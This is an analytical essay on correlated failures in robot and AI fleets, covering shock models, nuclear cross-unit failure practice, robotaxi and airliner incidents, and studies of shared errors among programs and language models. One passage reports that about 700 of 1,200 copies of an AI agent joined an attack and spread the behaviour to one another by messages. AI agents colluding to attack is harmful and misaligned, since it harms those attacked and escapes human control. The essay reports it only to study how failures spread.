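Pairwise data do put a ceiling on the worst case. A shock that affects more than half the fleet hits any given pair with a probability of at least one-quarter. If a pair misbehaves together only 0.05 times per mean lifetime, such shocks can arrive at most

0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 times per mean lifetime,

which is once in 5,000 days, or about 14 years. The floor is zero. An operator who could not tolerate losing half the fleet once in 14 years would learn from this that the risk might be too high, but not whether it is.

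Counting how often three robots misbehave together, instead of two, sometimes lowers the ceiling. In the binomial fleet, three given robots misbehave together 0.0025 times per mean lifetime. A shock that affects over half the fleet has at least a one-eighth chance of hitting all three, so the ceiling drops to 0.02 per mean lifetime, or once in 137 years. In the fleet with lethal shocks, three robots misbehave together as often as two do, so the ceiling does not change.

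Even the ceiling depends on an accurate β. In the fleet with lethal shocks, there is an 83% chance that ten years will pass without one. The operator would then estimate from the log that β is close to zero, and a ceiling based on that estimate would be far too low. A log of 10,000 robots contains about 50 million pairs, but they don't improve the estimate, because a single shock would have hit them all.

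Pairwise data and averages over all events therefore cannot determine the worst case. The analyst needs records of how many robots each shock affected, or a reason, based on the robots' design, to expect a particular distribution of the fraction affected.

### When shared causes make a system look better

The choice of model can even change whether shared causes appear harmful. *Impact of common-cause failures* (Tanguy, 2025) studies grids of elements like those engineers use to represent mobile phone networks. The grid fails when every element in some block fails, for example any 3 × 3 block in a 5 × 5 grid. Calculating the grid's availability, the share of time it works, requires the probability that any given number of elements are all working. If failures are dependent, the availability of a single element isn't enough to determine those probabilities, and each model gives different ones.

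Tanguy uses the beta-factor method, the binomial failure rate model and a Gaussian copula. In the copula, a normally distributed common factor sets the chance that each element works, another way to produce a random fraction. Under the beta-factor method, a small amount of common-cause failure lowers the 5 × 5 grid's availability if each element works more than about 21% of the time and raises it if each works less. Reliable elements are nearly always above that threshold. But the threshold rises as the grid grows, and Tanguy finds that for extremely large grids a little common-cause failure increases both the availability and the frequency of failures.

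Shared causes can raise availability because they bunch failures together, which leaves more time with none. The binomial fleet, for example, has no misbehaving robots on 49 days out of 50, whereas a fleet with independent failures at the same average rate would have about ten on a typical day and almost never none. A manager who reports incident-free days would prefer the binomial fleet, while a manager with enough staff to deal with 50 robots at once would prefer the independent fleet.

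### Failures shared across reactor units

Nuclear analysts face a much smaller version of this problem and haven't solved it. Many sites have two or more reactors with similar equipment, and one cause can affect several reactors. The U.S. database records common-cause events separately for each unit and type of component. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that by comparing failure reports, analysts can infer some events that span units or component types, but they know less about how strongly equipment is coupled across those groups.

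The same difficulty arises within one unit, where different systems may contain similar valves, breakers or fans. A group containing all of them would be too large and complex for the alpha-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models. NRC's standard plant models therefore leave out common-cause failures between systems, although NRC acknowledges that this understates the risk.

Overlapping groups can produce the opposite error. At one plant with five diesel generators and two reactors, the models had seven groups for each type of failure, including one with all five generators, one with the three from a single manufacturer, and several pairs. NRC recommends a single group for each reactor, made up of its own two generators and the backup either reactor can use. The grouping matters because failures across reactor units have been the largest contributor to risk in some assessments of plant events.

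The 0.1 multiplier for failures that cross between units is still an interim approach in NRC's December 2025 handbook, and the study that should replace it was still only planned when Ma and colleagues described it in July 2026. New evidence will accumulate slowly because, at the recent rate of about three common-cause events a year, with one in ten crossing between units, the database would gain about one such case every three years.

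A single factor may be adequate for a site with two reactors, but it doesn't determine how many robots could misbehave at once in a fleet spread across many places. Suppose that 10,000 robots work in 50 buildings, and that when a shared cause affects one building, there is a 10% chance that it also affects any given other building. If the cause reaches each of the other 49 independently, it affects about five of them on average, and the chance that it affects more than half of all 50 is less than one in a trillion. If instead one cause in ten comes through the update channel and reaches every building, while the other nine stay local, the chance of affecting more than half is one in ten. Both cases have the same factor of 0.1, so the operator has to record how many buildings each event reached to tell them apart.

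## Estimating how much of one fleet fails together

If an operator records x shocks in T years, a first estimate of the shock frequency is x/T per year. If F of the E robots exposed to a shock misbehave, a first estimate of the affected fraction is F/E.

Suppose a warehouse operator logs four shocks in eight years:

| Shock | Exposed robots (E) | Robots that misbehaved (F) | Affected fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
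| 1 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 90% |

Shocks occurred 0.5 times a year and affected 24% of the robots on average, but no single shock affected close to 24%, so the analyst should keep the whole list of fractions. If the fleet has since grown to 10,000, the same fractions would mean 200, 100, 300 and 9,000 robots. Two of these four numbers exceed 250, so the operator can expect more than 250 robots to misbehave together about once in four years.

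### Four incidents in one table

Public records of incidents rarely give both E and F. The table below covers an airliner, two incidents involving Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company), and one involving Apollo Go (the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu).

| Incident | Machines carrying the component | Machines active | Machines that failed | Time window | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
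| Airbus A320 family, October 2025 | About 6,000 | Not published | 1 | 4–5 seconds | Disputed |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | More than 2,500 in the whole fleet | 829 in the blackout area at some point | 63 or 64 removals by hand; 1,593 long stops by an unpublished number of cars | 11 hours | Power cut that darkened traffic lights |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | "Hundreds" or more than 1,000 | Not published | About 80 to more than 100 | One evening, from about 9 p.m. | "System malfunction" |
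| Waymo, construction zones, recall of June 2026 | Nearly 4,000 | Not published | "Multiple" incidents, no total | Separate occasions | Closed ramps |

No row gives both the number of active machines and the number that failed at the same moment, so the analyst can't calculate the fraction affected without making an assumption.

The Wuhan outage shows how wide the resulting range can be, because reports disagree on both the number of cars that stopped and the size of the fleet. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that police confirmed numerous Apollo Go cars had stopped in the road, but it attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) attributes a figure of more than 100 to the police themselves, and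 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report from July, gives 80 to 100. Reports differ even more on the fleet's size. The Los Angeles Times reports "hundreds" of robotaxis in the city, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000.

The fraction of cars that stopped was 8% if 80 of 1,000 stopped, or 33% if 100 of 300 did. Both figures are probably too low, because some of the cars must have been parked or charging at 9 p.m. If only about 100 were driving, all of them stopped. It would be most useful to know whether any Apollo Go car in the city kept going.

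How to count the stoppage also depends on its cause. According to 凤凰网, the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. If that is right, the analyst should model the platform as a known dependency and leave this event out of the data on hidden defects. But Baidu had still not published a cause five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Until it does, the analyst can calculate the result with and without the event in the hidden-defect data.

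### Recalled machines and failed machines

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the pitch-down probably happened while the aircraft was switching between two of its flight control computers. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

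Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to take immediate precautions. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 U.S. aircraft, about 550 of which had a configuration that might need a different computer or a modification.

The directive names 2,007 aircraft, and 550 aircraft may carry the suspect component. Neither figure is a count of aircraft that failed. An analyst who coded the recall as a mass failure would enter an affected fraction of 100%. Dividing the one known failure by 6,000 gives 0.017%, although many of the 6,000 would have been on the ground at the time.

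Even the one failure is uncertain. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), names the suspect version of the computer but describes its malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

A recall helps measure exposure. At most about 6,000 aircraft could have failed if a trigger had reached every one with the suspect computer at once. The repair dates also show how quickly the exposure ended. By December 1, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification. However, the suspect computers had stayed in service for the 29 days between the JetBlue incident and the alert. For the worst case, the analyst needs the number of machines exposed during that period, before repairs began.

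In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after multiple incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The trigger was local, because a car had to encounter a closed ramp. The analyst should therefore count each incident as one failure, regardless of the size of the recall, unless several cars entered a site together.

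Machines that an operator withdraws as a precaution haven't failed either. Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the day after the stoppage, and users could call cars again in some districts only in August. The suspension matters to anyone who relies on the service, but counting the idle cars as failures would raise the affected fraction to 100%.

### Counting stops, vehicles or moments

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stop lasting two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it.

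The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports on its website that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That figure is close to the number of stops, and a car can stop more than once. If it were a count of cars, nearly twice as many would have failed as were in the area.

The filing supports very different affected fractions, depending on what the analyst counts:

| What counts as failure | Number | Share of 829 cars |
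|---|---|---|
| Someone had to retrieve the car | 63 or 64, if no car needed it twice | 8% |
| The car made at least one long stop, if stops fell on cars at random | About 710 | 85% |
| The car was stopped at a given moment, if each stop lasted 2 minutes | 5 on average | 0.6% |
| The car was stopped at a given moment, if each stop lasted 20 minutes | 48 on average | 6% |

Each average in the last two rows is the number of stops times their length, divided by the 660 minutes in the period. The peak must have been higher, because Waymo says requests for help began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 p.m. Company representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March how long the cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't calculate the largest number stopped at one time.

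Some of these stops would have happened without the blackout, since Waymo notes that the total includes stops due to congestion, other drivers and routine road conditions. An analyst could estimate how many the blackout caused by subtracting the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday, but Waymo treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) provides data for a rough estimate, counting 42 reported incidents that afternoon and evening and six on the previous Saturday. If people reported the same share of incidents on both days, about one in seven of the incidents on the day of the blackout would have happened without it.

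### Shared causes and failures that spread

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the San Francisco power outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked without notable trouble for the first five hours of the outage. Then requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

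The cars made one another's problems worse, because every request lengthened the wait for the next car and every stopped car added to the congestion. Suppose 20 employees can each answer one request a minute. If cars send 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If a fleet two-thirds larger sends 25 a minute, the backlog grows by about five cars a minute at first, and nearly 100 cars could be waiting after 20 minutes.

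The shock models assume that a robot's chance of misbehaving in a given shock doesn't depend on how many other robots are exposed. That assumption fails when robots share a service with limited capacity. A shock that affects 1% of a fleet of 1,000 could affect 30% of a fleet of 2,000, so the analyst should model the queue for the service directly instead of multiplying the old fraction by the new fleet size.

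Waymo has since changed its system so that it can tell its cars about a regionwide outage and they don't need to ask for help at dark traffic lights, according to a company official cited in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should shorten the queue, but it also creates a new shared channel through which one wrong message could reach every car in the region.

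Software agents can influence one another more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 copies of an AI agent joined one attack. The copies exchanged messages, so the behaviour partly spread from one to another. When failures spread, the number of machines that fail depends on the contact between them as well as the defect they share.

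In a simple model of failures that spread through contact, let r be the average number of further robots that each misbehaving robot sets off. If r is below one, a single initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 2 and the robots mix freely, an outbreak that doesn't die out early reaches about 80% of a large fleet.

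An analyst can separate the effect of a shared cause from the effect of contact between robots by running isolated copies of the software on the same inputs. If 50 of 1,000 isolated copies misbehave, the shared cause affects about 5% of them. If 600 of 1,000 connected robots misbehave in the same situation, contact accounts for most of the difference. In a real incident, the analyst needs to know when each robot began to misbehave and which robots it had been in contact with. Simultaneous failures among robots that had no contact suggest a shared trigger, whereas a growing chain of failures among connected robots suggests spread. The response depends on the cause, because disconnecting the robots would slow a spreading failure but would not fix software that mishandles a date.

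### Small shared failures that go unrecorded

The blackout attracted news coverage and a public hearing, but smaller incidents attract much less attention. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, reports that San Francisco's emergency department logs dozens of Waymo incidents a month and that bus drivers have recorded more than 100. An analyst who relied only on national headlines would miss nearly all of them, including any in which several cars failed for the same reason.

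The A320 record may have a similar gap. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline already knew of a recurring autopilot fault that changed the aircraft's pitch, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. No court has established this, but if it is true, the table counts only one of several failures.

Missing the small events makes shocks look rarer and larger than they are. Suppose a fleet has 20 shocks in ten years, and its records include every large one but only some of the others:

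| Affected fraction | Shocks that happened | Shocks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency per year | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Average affected fraction | 5.3% | 12% |

The records understate the frequency of shocks by a factor of nearly three and overstate the average fraction of the fleet affected by a factor of more than two. These errors cancel in the estimate for shocks that affect more than half the fleet, so that estimate is still correct, at 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 a year.

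They no longer cancel if the analyst combines figures from different sources. For example, an operator might take the frequency of 2 a year from its own complete log and the fractions from news reports. It would then expect to lose more than half the fleet 2 × 1/7 ≈ 0.29 times a year, nearly three times too often. A safer method is to choose a minimum size above which the records are probably complete, such as 5% of the fleet, and estimate both the frequency and the fractions from events above that size. The operator can estimate the frequency of smaller shocks separately from its own logs.

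Failures in large events can be underreported because the people who would record them are busy dealing with them. SFMTA says its records very significantly undercount the disruption to its services during the blackout, because employees put running the transit system ahead of paperwork. It recorded 42 incidents, with about a quarter of the reports mentioning several cars, while Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency crews had moved its cars, but the city documented at least four. The estimated fraction of a fleet affected in a large event can therefore be too low, even when the average over all recorded events is too high.

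Companies also have reasons not to publish. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, January 9, 2026) reported that the company was not saying how many cars had stalled. Waymo claimed confidentiality at a hearing the same day and released the figures three weeks later in answer to a state judge's questions. A judge probably would not have asked about a smaller incident.

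### Estimating frequency from few shocks or none

If a fleet has had no recorded shocks, x/T gives a frequency of zero, which is far too confident. A better approach is to find the highest frequency that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If shocks arrive at random at a constant rate of μ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−μT). Setting this equal to 5% gives

μ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

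This is the 95% upper limit. Ten clean years allow up to 0.3 shocks a year, or about one every 3.3 years. Similar limits exist for records with a few shocks:

| Shocks recorded in ten years | Simple estimate per year | 95% upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |

The limit falls slowly, so an operator would need 300 years without a shock to show with the same confidence that shocks occur less than once a century. The limit also applies to shocks above a chosen size. An operator that has seen 20 small shocks in ten years, but none that affected half the fleet, can only say that shocks that large occur less than 0.3 times a year.

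A bigger fleet doesn't make up for a short record. An operator with 10,000 robots and one clean year has one year of evidence about faulty updates, not 10,000, because a faulty update reaches all the robots at once. For local triggers, more buildings lower the limit per building but not for the fleet as a whole. If 50 buildings each have one clean year, the limit is 3/50 = 0.06 shocks per building per year, which is still 3 a year across all 50. Pooling five separate fleets with two clean years each gives ten years of evidence about shocks that strike one fleet at a time, but only two years about an update that all five receive together.

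Operation must also be comparable across the T years. A robot maker that replaces its software every month can introduce a new defect each time, so it may make more sense to count releases than years. After 60 clean releases, the upper limit is about 3/60, or 5% per release. At 12 releases a year, the upper limit is 0.6 shocks a year, the same as after five clean years. If the maker switches to weekly releases and each one is as risky as before, the limit rises, even with no shocks observed, to 2.6 a year.

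Past events are worth keeping in an estimate of how often some shared defect will appear, even after the defects that caused them have been fixed. Airlines have replaced or modified the suspect A320 computers, and Waymo has changed how its cars handle a blackout, but if shared failures of robots are as varied as those in the NRC's diesel review, the next one will probably have a different cause. An analyst who deletes every event after the repair will always end up with a clean record. It makes sense to reduce the events' weight only if the company has also become better at finding defects before release.

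Finally, this limit holds only if the operator would have recorded every shock. If the operator notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/T, which is 0.6 shocks a year after ten years with none recorded.

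## Estimating how often different vendors' models fail together

An operator's log can show how much of one fleet a shock affects, but not whether the same shock would affect a competitor's robots, which run a different model. Multiplying the failure probabilities of makers A and B gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent, and building the models separately does not guarantee that. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write their own versions of a program, running all the versions side by side and taking the majority answer. The technique gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

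### Why separately built programs fail together

Two teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this observation into a formula. Imagine every team that might have taken on the job, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. If an analyst picks two teams at random and gives both programs the same input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

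P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure probability of one program and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty. Independence would give p² alone. A variance can't be negative, so programs chosen in this way never do better than independence on average, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that programs fail with probability 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. Then

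p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025.

When one program fails, the other also fails 42% of the time, compared with 0.6% if failures were independent. Assuming independence therefore gives a probability of 0.000036 that both fail, which is about 70 times too low. When two have failed, a third fails about half the time.

Models adapted from the same foundation model are even more likely to fail together. They are drawn from the possible adaptations of that one model, a much smaller set than everything the world's engineers could build. If the foundation model has a defect that fine-tuning rarely removes, nearly every adaptation fails on the inputs that trigger it and nearly none fails on other inputs. In the extreme case, θ is always zero or one, and joint failure is as likely as a single failure. With p still at 0.00599, joint failure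 is then 167 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent. Shared training data should have a similar but weaker effect, because it gives separately built models some of the same gaps.

### When different methods help

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the same algebra gives

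P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a camera is nearly useless in the dark, but a laser scanner works normally there. Dense fog, however, can make both fail.

The table uses the same numbers as before, so 1% of inputs are hard for each maker's model. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs changes.

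| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 | 70 times |
| 50% | 0.0013 | 35 times |
| 10% | 0.00026 | 7 times |
| 1% | 0.000036 | the same |
| 0% | 0.000011 | 0.3 times |

The two models fail independently when 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance. At an overlap of 10%, joint failure is seven times as likely as under independence, even though 90% of A's hard inputs are not hard for B. Joint failure is less likely than under independence only when the overlap is below 1%. Littlewood and Miller prove that this is possible in theory, but testing is needed to determine whether two particular makers have achieved it.

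### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to work out 241 yes-or-no results from simulated radar data. The last result was whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from that of a trusted reference program.

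Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases.

Assuming independence underestimates joint failures far more for larger groups than for pairs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, whereas independent programs would have done so about once in two million. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Multiplying the independent figure by ten, which corrects for pairs, would still badly underestimate how often three or more programs fail together.

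Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on all 323 of those cases. Other pairs were close to independent. One program failed 1,149 times and another 9,656 times, but they failed together on only 15 cases, compared with about 11 expected by chance. An average over all pairs would hide this difference, so an analyst with five robot makers should measure all ten pairs separately.

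About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, but programs that shared a fault did not always fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Their programs failed between 71 and 206 times each because of this, but there were only eight cases on which more than one of them failed. Two programs omitted the same special case in the geometry of three points in a line. One failed 231 times as a result and the other 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. An analyst who knows that two robot models share a defect therefore can't infer from that alone how often they will fail together, because it also depends on the rest of each program.

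Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. Their programmers were also students, although the most experienced of them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that contained several of the shared faults.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and made 69 attempts with different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

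Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Among the others, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One program that failed 10,469 times distorts this ratio of 3.7, which is lower than in the original experiment. That program's chance overlaps with the others account for about three-quarters of the 115 expected. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 coincident failures, where five were expected under independence.

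The published counts of matching pairs also imply that 16 programs (eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal) failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that encloses them. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a shared misunderstanding of geometry. If 48 robot makers had each installed one of these programs, a single input could have made a third of their robots fail at once.

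None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed on any of the million cases.

Voting still helped a great deal. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed. Part of this gain has little to do with diversity. At least 10,296 of the groups that never failed contained two or three programs that were already perfect. Dropping the worst program would have reduced the average from 387 to about 173 without any voting. The worst groups failed 419 times because at least two of their members shared the geometry mistake, which voting couldn't remove.

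A maker could run three models in each robot and have the robot follow the majority, but robots from three makers in the same warehouse do not vote on one another's movements. So for a mixed fleet, the number of models that fail on the same input matters more than whether a majority would have been right.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models are closer to robot foundation models than hand-written programs are, and there is far more data on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time in the larger set of models, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% in the smaller set, where random choice would give 33%.

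In the larger set, the rate at which two models agreed on their errors was about 7 percentage points higher when they came from the same company, and about 8 points higher when they had the same base architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. On the other test, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who compared only the suppliers' names would have considered those two models diverse.

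The 42% and 60% are not joint failure rates, because the calculation starts only after both models have failed. Take two invented pairs in which every model is wrong on 10% of questions:

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1% of questions | 60% |
| Pair 2 | 8% of questions | 30% |

By Kim and colleagues' measure, pair 1 is twice as strongly linked as pair 2. But the models in pair 1 fail together exactly as often as independent models would, while those in pair 2 fail together at eight times the independent rate. An analyst of a mixed fleet needs the middle column, because two robots can fail together even when their models give different wrong answers. If one robot's vision network mistakes a child for a box and another's mistakes the child for a shadow, both robots may drive on. Agreement on the wrong answer matters at the next step, when the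 analyst judges whether all the robots will do the same harmful thing.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a newer measure that can be split into the two parts. Its denominator includes every case in which at least one model was wrong, and one of its factors is J, the probability that both were wrong in those cases. If each model errs with probability p, both fail with probability 2pJ / (1 + J). For example, if p = 10% and J = 0.5, both models fail on 6.7% of questions. The paper also has each model answer every question five times, which matters for models that may give a different answer on each run.

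### An all-wrong rate that fell to zero

Some studies go beyond pairs and count the cases that every model in a set gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) reports this all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, there were 17 questions out of 330 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. The best statistical models Chen could fit to the pairwise data predicted only about half that rate. Chen also proved that pairwise figures can't determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models, as the shock models suggest.

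*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) reports in a September 2026 correction that an audit traced all 17 questions behind the 5.2% figure to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no model's response could match, and in the other, the response had been cut off. The corrected count is 0 of 330, though the proof still holds.

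Other results shrank in the same way. In the June version, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 science questions once the multiple-choice options were removed. Most of those 10 could not be answered without their options, and at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that could. All the models had also appeared to fail the same five of 63 programming problems, but at least one model solved each problem once the grader accepted every correct output. Across all the tests, the only question that every model still fails is one of 124 in a multiple-choice set, and independent raters considered it ambiguous.

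*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier study, had the same problem. It found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. The study reports that for six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent joint failures that comes from errors in the test. Suppose two models fail independently on 2% of questions, so both really fail on 0.04%. If another 1% of questions have a wrong reference answer, both models appear to fail on about 1.04%, or 26 times the true rate. Robot tests have similar faults, such as an object too heavy for any of the grippers or a simulator that doesn't register a completed task. An analyst should therefore examine every case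 that all the models fail before counting it as a joint failure.

Models can still fail together even if the corrected rate is zero. By the same reasoning as for a clean operating record, 0 of 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The rate at which all 67 models are wrong is also a very poor guide to shared failures in a fleet that uses three of them. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no case in a million tests made all 27 programs fail, but three or more programs failed together on 704 cases.

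### Failure overlap between robot models

Data on robots are scarce, but two studies from the autumn of 2026 allow a rough calculation. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in images and text, on the same 157 robot planning tasks. The best, OpenAI's Astra, completed 126.

| Models | Tasks that none of them completed | Share of 157 |
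|---|---|---|
| Astra | 31 | 20% |
| Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 13% |
| Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable | 17 | 11% |
| All ten | 15 | 10% |

Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had the fewest shared failures, at 20 tasks, or 13%. Adding a second supplier removed about a third of the failures, but adding the other eight models removed only five more. After Chen's correction, the 15 tasks that every model failed deserve an audit for faulty tasks and scoring. An unfinished task is also not necessarily misbehaviour, since a robot that stands still and one that drops a pan both fail to put the pan away.

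Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested models that control a robot arm directly. They ran four of them in simulation on the same 600 combinations of task, starting position and instruction, and compared the arm's path between models. Of the 3,600 matched pairs of runs, both models succeeded in 2,588, only one failed in 923 and both failed in 89.

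The overlap was very uneven. The closely related OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT accounted for 64 of the 89 joint failures, while each of the other five pairs had between 1 and 11. Those 64 are more than independence could explain. Even if these two models had accounted for all 367 of the four models' failures, split evenly, chance would be expected to produce only 56 joint failures. The counts also imply that all four models failed together on at most three of the 600 combinations.

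This is consistent with shared ancestry making models fail together, but it comes from one related pair on one simulated test. The 600 combinations come from 200 starting scenes, each with three wordings of the instruction, so they provide less information than 600 separate scenes would. Lin and colleagues also ran each model only once per combination, and two of the four models select actions partly at random, so some outcomes could change on a second run. They cite other work that found little agreement between models in which cluttered scenes they could handle.

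Tests on real robot arms have so far compared the kinds of failure that different models show. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that all the models it tested sometimes repeated a movement in a loop or lost their grip. That suggests common weaknesses, but without a trial-by-trial comparison it doesn't show whether the models fail in the same situations. There seems to be no public data set of matched trials for commercial robots from different makers, so anyone who needs a figure for such a fleet will have to run the tests or estimate it by judgement.

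### When robots meet different inputs

All these experiments give every model the same input, but two robots in different buildings see different things. This is a serious objection because Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes the same inputs. If each robot sees a scene drawn at random and independently of the other's, the probability that both fail is p², no matter how much the scenes vary in difficulty, and the factor of 70 in the earlier example disappears.

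But robots' scenes are rarely independent, because weather, lighting and seasonal decorations affect many places at once. Estimates should use how much the failure rate varies between such conditions, since differences between scenes under the same condition average out over the fleet. In the table below, each robot always sees its own scene, and 1% of all scenes are hard, as before. The rows differ in how the hard scenes are spread over time.

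| When hard scenes occur | Share of scenes that are hard at those times | Chance that a robot fails at those times | Chance that two robots both fail, compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | 1% | 0.6% | the same |
| One day in 10 | 10% | 5% | 7 times |
| One day in 50 | 50% | 25% | 35 times |
| One day in 100 | 100% | 50% | 70 times |

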